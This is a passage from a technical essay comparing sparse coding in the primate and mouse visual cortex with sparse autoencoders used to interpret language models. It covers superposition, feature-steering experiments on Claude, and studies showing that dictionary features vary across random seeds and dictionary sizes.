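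| Causal role | Suppression between similar neurons partly fits explaining away, but the most similar ones excite each other |
| Organisation | Somatostatin cells may carry the inhibition; nobody has established how the whole circuit divides the work |

Predictive models belong almost entirely in the first row. A score of 73% means that a model describes quite precisely how responses depend on images, but it doesn't show that anything downstream uses the differences the model captures.

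The lesion evidence in the second row also needs careful interpretation. In zebra finches, suddenly switching off one song region immediately disrupts singing, probably by disturbing other circuits, but the song recovers after permanent damage to that region. Monkeys with V1 damage also regain some visually guided behaviour after months or years. Zhaoping attributes this to reorganisation elsewhere in the brain, which is plausible given how long it takes. Damaging V1 removes all its functions, so the lesion can't show by itself that the eyes follow a saliency map. The link between V1's first response and how quickly the animal looks is more specific evidence.

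Hu and colleagues also advise treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Most V1 research takes the single neuron as its unit. If the right unit is instead the small pool that Chettih and Harvey suggested, the causal-role entry for sparse coding would look stronger. Testing this requires identifying the pools independently of the result they are supposed to explain.

The table does not make clear that its evidence comes from different species, so it is uncertain which findings hold across them. The detailed comparisons of receptive fields come mostly from macaques and cats, the evidence on gaze mainly from monkeys and people, and the single-neuron stimulation from mice. Neurons in macaque V1 may compete in the same way as those in layer 2/3 of mouse V1, but the minimodels for the two species differ, with about 32 second-layer features per neuron in mice and seven in macaques.

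## The case that sparse dictionaries reveal what an AI model computes

Single neurons in a language model are often hard to interpret, so AI researchers soon had to ask which unit to study instead. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, its activations. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Supporters of sparse dictionaries think the meaningful units are patterns spread across many neurons, and that a method descended from Olshausen and Field's can find them.

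### More concepts than neurons

A network with a separate neuron for each concept could store only as many concepts as it has neurons. It could store more if each concept were instead a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across all the neurons, and the directions overlapped. This is called superposition.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in tiny networks that had to compress five input features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

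In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the weighted sum that detects it equals 1. The sums for its two neighbours equal 0.31 and the other two are negative, so a threshold of 0.31 leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3, on either side of feature 2, are both present with strength 1, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. The two numbers are then the same as for a weak feature 2 alone, and a sparseness penalty would wrongly favour that interpretation. If each feature is independently present in 10% of inputs, features 1 and 3 coincide in only 1%, so this confusion adds little to the network's average error.

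The number of directions nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger networks have room for many more features. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) proved in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that one weighted sum and one threshold per feature can identify the active features if few enough are active. With d neurons and directions spread as evenly as possible, this works for every combination of up to roughly √d active features, and for almost all random combinations of up to roughly d/log n, where n is the total number of features. The proofs assume that each feature is either fully on or fully off.

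It is harder to establish whether large models store concepts this way. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) showed a vision network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The activations for the two separate pictures added up to approximately the activations for the combined one. Across ten examples, the effect was significant in the activations but not in the pixels, which fits the earlier point that light from overlapping objects doesn't simply add. This supports the idea that concepts combine by addition, but it doesn't show that the network stores more concepts than it has neurons.

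Neurons with mixed responses don't establish that a network uses superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with one neuron, either on or off, that must predict which of four equally common tokens comes next. If the neuron turns on only for inputs that lead to token A, the average prediction error (log-loss) is about 0.82. If it turns on for both A and B, the error falls to 0.69. The network predicts better when its neuron responds to two unrelated kinds of input, even though there is no superposition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, accordingly still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and add that dictionary methods can find readable features even without it.

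### From photographs to language models

If the hypothesis is right, a list of activations is a sum of a few directions from a large set. Olshausen and Field modeled image patches with the same equation, using pixels instead of activations, so their method is an obvious one to try.

Researchers were applying sparse coding to word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words based on the words that appear near them, well before modern chatbots existed. Klindt and colleagues recount that Faruqui and others tested the resulting dimensions on people in 2015. Participants saw a few words that scored highly on one dimension, plus one that didn't belong, and had to pick the odd one out. They were right 57% of the time with the original dimensions and 71% with the sparse ones. In 2018 Arora and others found that the vector for "tie" was a sum of several learned directions, including one near words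 for clothing and another near words for sports results. By 2021 researchers had applied sparse coding to BERT, a language model from Google.

In 2022, shortly after Elhage and colleagues' paper, researchers at the AI company Conjecture proposed a small neural network, the sparse autoencoder, as a way to undo superposition that took little computation. Like Olshausen and Field, whose 1996 paper they cited, they first tested their method on artificial data with known patterns planted in it. The data contained twice as many patterns as dimensions. The autoencoder recovered almost all of them, over nearly a tenfold range of sparseness penalties and with dictionaries up to about eight times larger than necessary. When the penalty was too weak, it rebuilt the data well but learned the wrong patterns.

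The Conjecture team then tried the method on a small language model, whose true features nobody knew. The results looked different enough from those on the artificial data that the team couldn't say whether it had found the model's features.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the basic form, which goes essentially like this:

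1. Researchers run a language model on a large body of text and record its activations at one point inside the network. Each token gives a list of numbers, x.
2. The encoder computes a score for every feature i, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant: wᵢ·x + bᵢ.
3. A threshold turns negative scores into zero, leaving the feature's activity fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ).
4. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its activity and adds up the results, plus a constant c: x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ.
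5. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions together to reduce the loss |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The directions form the dictionary, and each one is a feature. The loss is the 1996 cost with the absolute-value penalty. As in the 1996 model, the directions must be kept from growing longer, so designers commonly fix the length of each at 1.

The penalty also shrinks correct activities, which is why the competitive network for the two-pixel camera settled at 0.9 instead of 1. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) avoided this by dropping the penalty. Their encoder keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is just the squared error. Researchers can then choose the number of active features directly, instead of adjusting λ to reach that number.

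Keeping only the largest scores restores some competition, since whether a feature survives depends on the others' scores. But it doesn't correct for overlap between patterns. Suppose the camera's encoder uses the patterns themselves as weights, so that the picture (1, 0) gives scores of 1 and 0.8. With k = 1, the autoencoder rebuilds the picture perfectly. With k = 2, it keeps both scores and produces (1.64, 0.48), because it represents the same input twice.

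### One pass instead of competition

The largest departure from Olshausen and Field is in the inference, which takes a single pass with no inhibition between features. That looks like the independent thresholding that gave such a poor copy of (1, 0) in the camera example. The autoencoder has a way out, however, because its encoder weights don't have to match its decoder directions. For the camera's two patterns, φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0.8, 0.6), they could be as follows:

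| Encoder | Weights for unit 1 | Weights for unit 2 | Scores when the picture is φ₁ | Scores when the picture is φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the patterns | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 1 |
| Learned separately | (1, −1.33) | (0, 1.67) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

The separate weights distinguish the patterns perfectly without competition. Unit 1 has a negative weight on the second pixel, which is active only when the picture contains φ₂. Real autoencoders also seem to use encoder weights that differ from their decoder directions. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose comments accompany Bricken and colleagues' paper, compared the two for each feature in his own autoencoder. The median cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was only 0.5. The cosine similarity in the second row of the table is 0.6.

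The trick doesn't always work when the dictionary has more elements than dimensions. If we add (0, 1) to the camera's dictionary as a third pattern, unit 2 must stay silent for both (1, 0) and (0, 1) at every brightness. The first requires a weight of zero or less on the first pixel, and the second requires the same on the second pixel, so unit 2 can't respond to its own pattern. The competitive network handles all three patterns. The problem may be less severe in a large model, where directions can lie much closer to right angles, but more training can't remove it.

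Researchers accept a single-pass encoder mainly to save computation. Barez and colleagues note that a separate search for every list of activations doesn't scale to modern language models. Bricken and colleagues also worried that the classic search methods were "too strong" and might extract features that the language model itself could not access. Like the encoder, a layer of a language model computes weighted sums followed by a simple nonlinear step, so the encoder should find roughly what the next layer could find. I think this is a good argument against very powerful encoders, but a weaker one for stopping at a single pass, since a model with dozens of layers could spread a longer calculation over several of them.

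### The founding dictionaries and their successors

The 1996 dictionary had 192 elements. Those for language models grew far beyond that within two years.

| | Model | Features | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer language model, 512 neurons at the point studied | 512 to 131,072 | 8 billion lists of activations |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | About 1, 4 and 34 million | Text activations from the middle layer |
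| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | 40 billion tokens |

The second row comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But about 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary and about 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, reduced the share of dead features to 7%, partly by starting each feature's encoder weights equal to its decoder direction.

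A dictionary can explain most of the variance in a model's activations without preserving what the model can do. To measure how much is preserved, researchers replace the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and run the rest of the model. Bricken and colleagues compared the resulting damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero. On that scale, their main dictionary of 4,096 features preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction. The GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2% on a similar scale, but Gao and colleagues distrusted the number because zeroing the activations at the point they studied does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. By their preferred measure, GPT-4 running on the reconstruction predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The dictionary therefore omitted or distorted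 a good deal of what GPT-4 used.

As of late 2026, the original penalty serves mainly as a baseline, according to Barez and colleagues. Common replacements include Gao and colleagues' rule and Batch Top-k, which fixes the total number of active features across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more than others. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each feature and leave scores above it unchanged. Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses this form.

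Other variants change what the dictionary describes. A transcoder predicts a component's output from its input, so its features describe a transformation and not just a state. A crosscoder learns one set of features for several layers, or for two models that researchers want to compare.

### Readable features that change behaviour

Supporters can point to features that are much easier to interpret than neurons. One of Bricken and colleagues' features responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. To check more typical cases, one author scored randomly chosen features and neurons without knowing which was which. A score above 8 meant the unit was quite easy to interpret. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means he usually couldn't even guess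 what a neuron represented.

Some features in Claude 3 Sonnet are abstract. One responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionary only on text. Another responds to a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, to division by zero and to other programming errors, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. The features aren't simply copies of neurons. Of those sampled from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

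Similar features also appear across models. Bricken and colleagues trained two language models that differed only in their random starting state, fitted a dictionary to each, and matched every feature in one with the most similar feature in the other. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Part of the gap may arise because each feature had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron had 512. Several features resemble ones that other groups had reported in different models. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for recurring features and circuits across models, but less for the stronger claim that whole representations converge.

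The most persuasive evidence comes from interventions. Templeton and colleagues held chosen features at artificial values while the model ran. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned up the programming-error feature, it produced a false error message for correct code. When they turned that feature strongly down and gave the model faulty code, it produced the output the code would have given without the bug.

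Templeton and colleagues got an even more specific result with a feature that responds to functions that add numbers, including functions that do so only by calling another function. They gave Claude a function that multiplies its two inputs and asked for the result with 1 and 2. Claude normally answered 2. When they turned up the addition feature, it answered 3 and said the function returns the sum. The feature's label predicts this answer, which general disruption would be unlikely to produce.

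These were hand-picked examples, and the features were often set to several times their natural levels. The same objection applies to the experiments that stimulated a hundred similar V1 neurons at once. Templeton and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to tell whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations. Still, a label based on the inputs that activate a feature correctly predicted the effect of changing it, and a catalogue of receptive fields can't provide that kind of evidence.

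### What researchers fit and what they check

Olshausen and Field compared their dictionary with neural recordings they hadn't used to fit it, so the match could have failed. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the same activations it is meant to explain, so if it reconstructs them well, it has only done what it was trained to do. This is like fitting a dictionary to recordings from V1 and then offering it as an account of those recordings. Testing the autoencoder on activations from new text would reveal memorisation but wouldn't provide an independent comparison. The AI equivalent of the 1996 result would be a dictionary learned from text alone that matched a language model's activations.

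| | V1 | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary fitted to | Photographs | The model's own activations |
| Independent check | Receptive fields measured separately | Effects on the model's output |
| An element stands for | A neuron | A direction across many neurons |
| Role of inference | A hypothesis about what V1 does | A measuring tool outside the model |
| Recording | A sample of neurons, with noise | Every activation, exactly |
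| Intervention | Small or coarse changes to some neurons | Any change to any activation |

The second row gives the supporters' answer to the missing check. The autoencoder gets no information about how the rest of the model uses the activations, so Bricken and colleagues could use those later effects as a test. When they removed the Arabic feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. Removing a pattern that existed only in the training text, and that the model did not use, would not have had this effect.

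This check shows that a direction affects the model's output, but not that the dictionary divides the activations as the model does. Suppose a model used separate directions for bridges and for San Francisco, and an autoencoder learned a mixture of the two. Turning up the mixture would probably produce text about the Golden Gate Bridge, so the label would look right. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

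Sceptics of the V1 match argue that the shared filters may reflect only the edges in photographs, and the same objection applies to features that recur across models. Two language models trained on the same text might share an Arabic feature because the text contains Arabic, whatever either model does with it. Bricken and colleagues partly tested this objection by shuffling the weights of their language model and fitting a new dictionary. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file", and the researchers could make little sense of most others. Training had therefore given the activations structure that did not come from the text alone, at least in a one-layer model.

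AI researchers have much better access to the networks they study than neuroscientists have to the brain. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that they can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the network on any input. They can also rerun a language model on the same text with one feature changed and measure every later activation. In V1, Chettih and Harvey had to average over thousands of neuron pairs to detect one neuron's effect on others.

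## Whether a dictionary's features belong to the model or to the fit

Many learning methods find similar oriented filters in photographs, so those filters are weak evidence of how V1 acquired its own. Sparse autoencoders have the reverse problem, because applying one method twice to the same activations can produce dictionaries that differ in many features. If both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, it is unclear which features belong to the language model and which come from the fit.

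### When only one dictionary fits

Sparse coding isn't always ambiguous in this way. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that only one dictionary fits the data if three conditions hold:

- Every data point is exactly a sum of at most k elements from a fixed dictionary of m elements.
- No two different choices of activities, each with at most k active elements, give the same data point.
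- The data include enough examples of every combination of k elements. If the activities are random, k + 1 examples of each combination are enough.

Any m-element dictionary that rebuilds every data point from at most k of its elements must then match the original, except in the order and scale of its elements. The choice of algorithm does not matter as long as it finds such a dictionary.

The two-pixel camera with the patterns (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) meets these conditions when k is 1. Adding the pattern (0, 1) and allowing two active elements breaks the second condition, because the picture (0.8, 0.6) then has more than one description.

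Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended the result to noisy data. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered elements grows at most in proportion to it. Their theorem also covers cases where the researcher overestimates the dictionary's size. Suppose the true dictionary has 100 elements, each element occurs in two kinds of combination, and the researcher allows for 105 elements. The theorem guarantees recovery of at least 95 of the original elements. If each element occurs in ten kinds of combination, the guarantee drops to 55.

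Language-model activations probably don't meet these conditions. Almost every randomly chosen dictionary satisfies the second condition if the data have at least 2k dimensions. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, is well above that threshold, with 768 dimensions at the points researchers usually study and about 64 active features in a typical autoencoder. But a trained model's features aren't randomly chosen, and several may lie in the same plane. The theorem also requires more than 10¹⁸⁰ data points for 16,384 features with 64 active at a time, while researchers typically train on about a billion. Nobody knows the true number of features, and the reconstructions usually miss a tenth or more of the variance, which is a lot of noise. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing them removes the guarantee of a unique dictionary but doesn't prove that many dictionaries fit.

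Training may not find the right dictionary even when the data are sparse sums. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 patterns in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. The patterns were far more crowded than in the Conjecture team's earlier test. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

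When all the patterns were equally common, the autoencoder that keeps the k largest scores recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to find them. The other three recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. When some patterns were thousands of times rarer than others, which is more realistic, the best autoencoder recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered patterns were common ones. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, so you couldn't tell from that figure which had recovered more patterns.

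### The same activations and a different random start

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, but researchers can at least check whether two fits agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on activations from Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both runs used the same activations in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

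Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one so that the average similarity between partners was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. This rule is fairly demanding, because among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to any given direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15.

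By this rule, the two runs shared 42% of their features. The figure was 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 features fitted to the larger model Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on the small model, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight. Features that recurred more often tended to be easier to interpret, but some that recurred less often also had good explanations. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10, so a researcher with only the second dictionary might have missed the first feature.

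*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had given a more reassuring result a year earlier, reporting that its training runs were robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose think the difference comes from dictionary size and autoencoder type. In their own tests, larger dictionaries agreed less, longer training increased agreement, and autoencoders with the original sparseness penalty agreed more than those that keep only the k largest scores.

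### Splitting and merging

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes its features. Bricken and colleagues noticed that one feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. If splitting were the only change, a larger dictionary would just be a more detailed version of a smaller one.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some reduced the reconstruction error, which means they carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. For example, the 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-feature dictionary had nothing similar. Other features increased the error because they repeated what the smaller dictionary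 already represented, and were useful only as replacements for existing features.

Some of the replacements resembled two or more features in the smaller dictionary, so features can merge as well as split. Leask and colleagues explain this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square", while a dictionary of nine can have a single feature for each combination. Suppose the colour and shape directions have length 1 and lie at right angles. If "blue" and "square" each have an activity of 1, the absolute-value penalty is 2. A single "blue square" feature of length 1 rebuilds the same activations with an activity, and therefore a penalty, of only 1.41. Training therefore favours nine features, even though the network was built from six. Garfinkle and Hillar have to limit the size of the dictionary for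 a similar reason. Without a limit, a dictionary with a separate element for every data point would always be the sparsest.

Leask and colleagues then looked for merged features in a real dictionary. They fitted a second, much smaller autoencoder to the directions of 49,152 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into elements for science, famous people, German things and words that start with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many features may contain something that this decomposition misses.

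Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advise researchers to try several sizes for each task. Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland had similarly found that larger dictionaries for photographs contained shapes that smaller ones lacked.

### Unstable features in stable subspaces

When a feature fails to reappear, the new dictionary may have missed part of the activations or divided the same part differently. To try to distinguish these cases, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often each feature had a close match in the other runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

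| Autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute-value penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| k largest scores | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

With the k-largest rule, the average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. That is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, perhaps because the dictionary was half as large and came from a different part of a different model. Longer training helped at first, but about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

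The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. Removing a set of stable features also damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly made up for how rarely the unstable features were active.

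Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same subspace, meaning the same set of directions and all their mixtures. One of their experiments shows how this could happen. They planted 80 patterns that pointed in unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in one plane, then trained autoencoders from several random starts. The 80 reappeared almost every time, but the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. Two directions are enough to rebuild any point in a plane, so different runs could learn different directions. Such a dictionary violates Hillar and Sommer's second condition.

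In GPT-2 the shared subspace is much larger than a plane. The unstable features spread over about 60% of the available dimensions by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Because the region is so large, the finding that two runs both use it is weaker than the planted example suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that other causes may explain some of the instability. Hu and colleagues nevertheless cite the result as an example of organisation that is stable above the level of single features.

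Stability doesn't guarantee that features are correct either. Principal components analysis gives the same components every time, but for the two-pixel camera, neither component was a pattern the camera produced. The absolute-value penalty gives the most stable features in the table but the worst reconstruction, so part of that stability may come from the method's bias.

### What an autoencoder's design can find

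Those preferences are partly built into the encoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term "receptive field" for the set of activations that switch a feature on. In an autoencoder with a simple threshold, this set is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a feature can match a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. JumpReLU autoencoders have the same restriction.

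Keeping the k largest scores gives more flexible boundaries, but it uses the same number of features for every input. That suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions, but concepts in language models seem to vary in how many they need. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts lie along a single direction, while the days of the week form a circle, which needs two dimensions. They designed an autoencoder that allows for curved boundaries and unequal dimensions, and it identified concepts that the standard designs missed. Two autoencoders with similar reconstruction errors may therefore reveal different concepts in the same model.

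Combining features can pick out concepts that a single feature cannot, but only some of them. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which concepts a group of threshold features can pick out when all of them have to be active. For example, if a target has a bullseye with a ring around it, several flat boundaries can enclose the bullseye, but any region they form that contains the whole ring also contains the bullseye, so no such group can isolate the ring. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a feature can seem to respond to unrelated things only because people have no word for what its inputs share.

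O'Neill and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the single-pass encoder can't always recover the correct activities, even when an ideal method could. In their simplest case, a network stores three features in two dimensions, with at most two active at once. The encoder computes three scores, each a weighted sum of the same two numbers, so the scores always lie on a plane in three-dimensional space. The correct activities don't all lie on one plane, and applying a threshold to each score separately can't correct the mismatch for every input.

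This is consistent with Ivanitskiy and colleagues' proof, which was only about identifying the active features, whereas O'Neill and Klindt also require the encoder to get their strengths right. In their simulations with 16 features, eight dimensions and three active features, encoders with an extra layer consistently predicted the true activities better than the standard encoder. On GPT-2, more elaborate encoders gave features about as interpretable as the standard encoder's.

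An encoder's limits can also affect the dictionary, because the two train together. The single-pass encoder failed on the three-pattern camera, but an autoencoder can still reconstruct every picture from that camera with zero error if it leaves out the middle pattern and represents it as a mixture of the other two. Its dictionary would then lack a pattern that the camera produces.

### Networks with random weights

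The V1 debate suggests a more basic check, which is to fit dictionaries to an untrained network that receives the same text. This check is needed because a dictionary's features might mostly reflect the input, like the oriented filters that Brito and Gerstner obtained with many different learning rules.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained vectors for the input tokens and randomised everything else. They also used the models as they were before training. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so the same token never had the same vector twice.

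For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations of 100 features from examples of what activated them. It then used each explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples had activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the scores for the noise control were close to chance. The features were explainable whether or not the network had been trained, as long as it received consistent text. In the terms used earlier for V1, a high score has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is little evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

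Part of the reason may be simple algebra. Suppose the vectors entering a layer are already a sparse code of the text, x = Dz, where D is a dictionary and z is a list of mostly zero activities. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

A random layer passes on the sparse structure because it changes only the dictionary, not the activities. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps preserved this structure and perhaps added to it.

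One good reason not to read too much into this is that averages over features can hide differences in the kinds of features found. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. Another is that a random network also does some computation, if only by carrying each token's identity forward, so features that reflect this computation aren't errors.

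Other comparisons do separate trained networks from random ones, including Bricken and colleagues' test with shuffled weights. Heap and colleagues also saw larger gaps between trained and random networks in their smaller models. Another group found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its meaningful concepts are already rare in the input, whereas a useful chess concept may not be. They claim only that high explanation scores can't show that autoencoders have found learned features, not that autoencoders fail to find them.

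Reproducibility is a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the explanation scores could stay high. This is a little surprising, because one might expect features that merely copied the structure of the text to recur as well. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, too many for each to have its own feature in a dictionary of 16,384, so each run may group them differently.

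### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B, but kept some parts of the autoencoders at or near their random starting values. The middle column below comes from JumpReLU autoencoders, and the last from autoencoders that limit the number of active features per batch. The editing score measures how well changing a few features alters one fact about a subject, such as which country a city is in, without altering other facts about it.

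| Version | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 79% | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 58% | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 60% | 0.63 |

The version kept near its random start also had almost the same explanation score as the fully trained one, 0.88 against 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't confirm that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found a further reason for doubt in vision models, where common measures of interpretability did not agree with one another or with an explanation-based score. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

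However, "near a random start" allows more learning than the phrase suggests. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, but it could still turn far enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a pattern originally at right angles to it. That is a large change in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The versions with truly fixed parts did clearly worse on both measures in the table, though they came close on a simpler test of whether a single feature could identify a topic or a language. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on these scores, but much weaker evidence that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the tests.

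### What a description that isn't unique can support

Different descriptions of the same thing can all be true. A picture of a blue square can be described correctly with two features, "blue" and "square", or with one, "blue square". Paulo and Belrose therefore recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. A feature that reliably detects Arabic text is useful for that purpose even if another training run would have divided Arabic into three features.

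This reply works for claims about what a particular feature detects, but less well for claims about how the model divides up its information. A network that handles colour and shape separately might correctly process a green triangle it had never been shown, while one that stored only whole combinations might not. The two dictionaries could describe the old pictures equally well but suggest different predictions about the new one.

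The reply fails for claims that a model lacks a feature. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for instance, that the model will never lie. If a third of a dictionary's features appear in none of eight other runs, a feature's absence from one dictionary is poor evidence that the model lacks it.

### Telling ambiguity from a failed search

Researchers also disagree about why the dictionaries differ. Paulo and Belrose blame training, which can settle on any of many solutions that are each better than those close to it. Gerasimov and colleagues emphasise subspaces that several sets of features describe equally well. Both could be right about different features. Better training can fix only the first problem, because in the second there is no single best set of features to find.

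Researchers could test this by taking two dictionaries that disagree, replacing their encoders with full sparse inference, and comparing their losses on new text. If the losses were equal, the activations would not determine which dictionary to choose, at least under that definition of loss. If one dictionary had a clearly lower loss, the other would be the result of an incomplete search. They could first check the method on networks in which they had planted the features, including rare features and features that share a plane.

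To show that a feature belongs to the model, researchers would need to vary the seed, the dictionary's size and the autoencoder's design, and repeat the fits on a network with random weights. A feature that kept appearing in the trained network but not in the random one would be hard to dismiss as a product of the fit or of the input text. It could still be a pattern that training produced in the activations but no later layer uses.

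## Whether dictionary features take part in the model's computation

A pattern that no later layer uses can still get its own feature, because a sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct everything its layer encodes.

Suppose a small network scores restaurant reviews. One of its layers holds two numbers, warmth and formality, which both stay between 0 and 3 on ordinary reviews. The rest of the network computes

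score = warmth + max(0, formality − 5)

An autoencoder fitted to this layer needs a feature for each number, and anyone could label both features correctly from the reviews that activate them. But formality never reaches 5, so it never affects the score. Real models also carry unneeded information. Hu and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which models encoded linguistic properties their training task didn't require.

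### Removing, amplifying and swapping a feature

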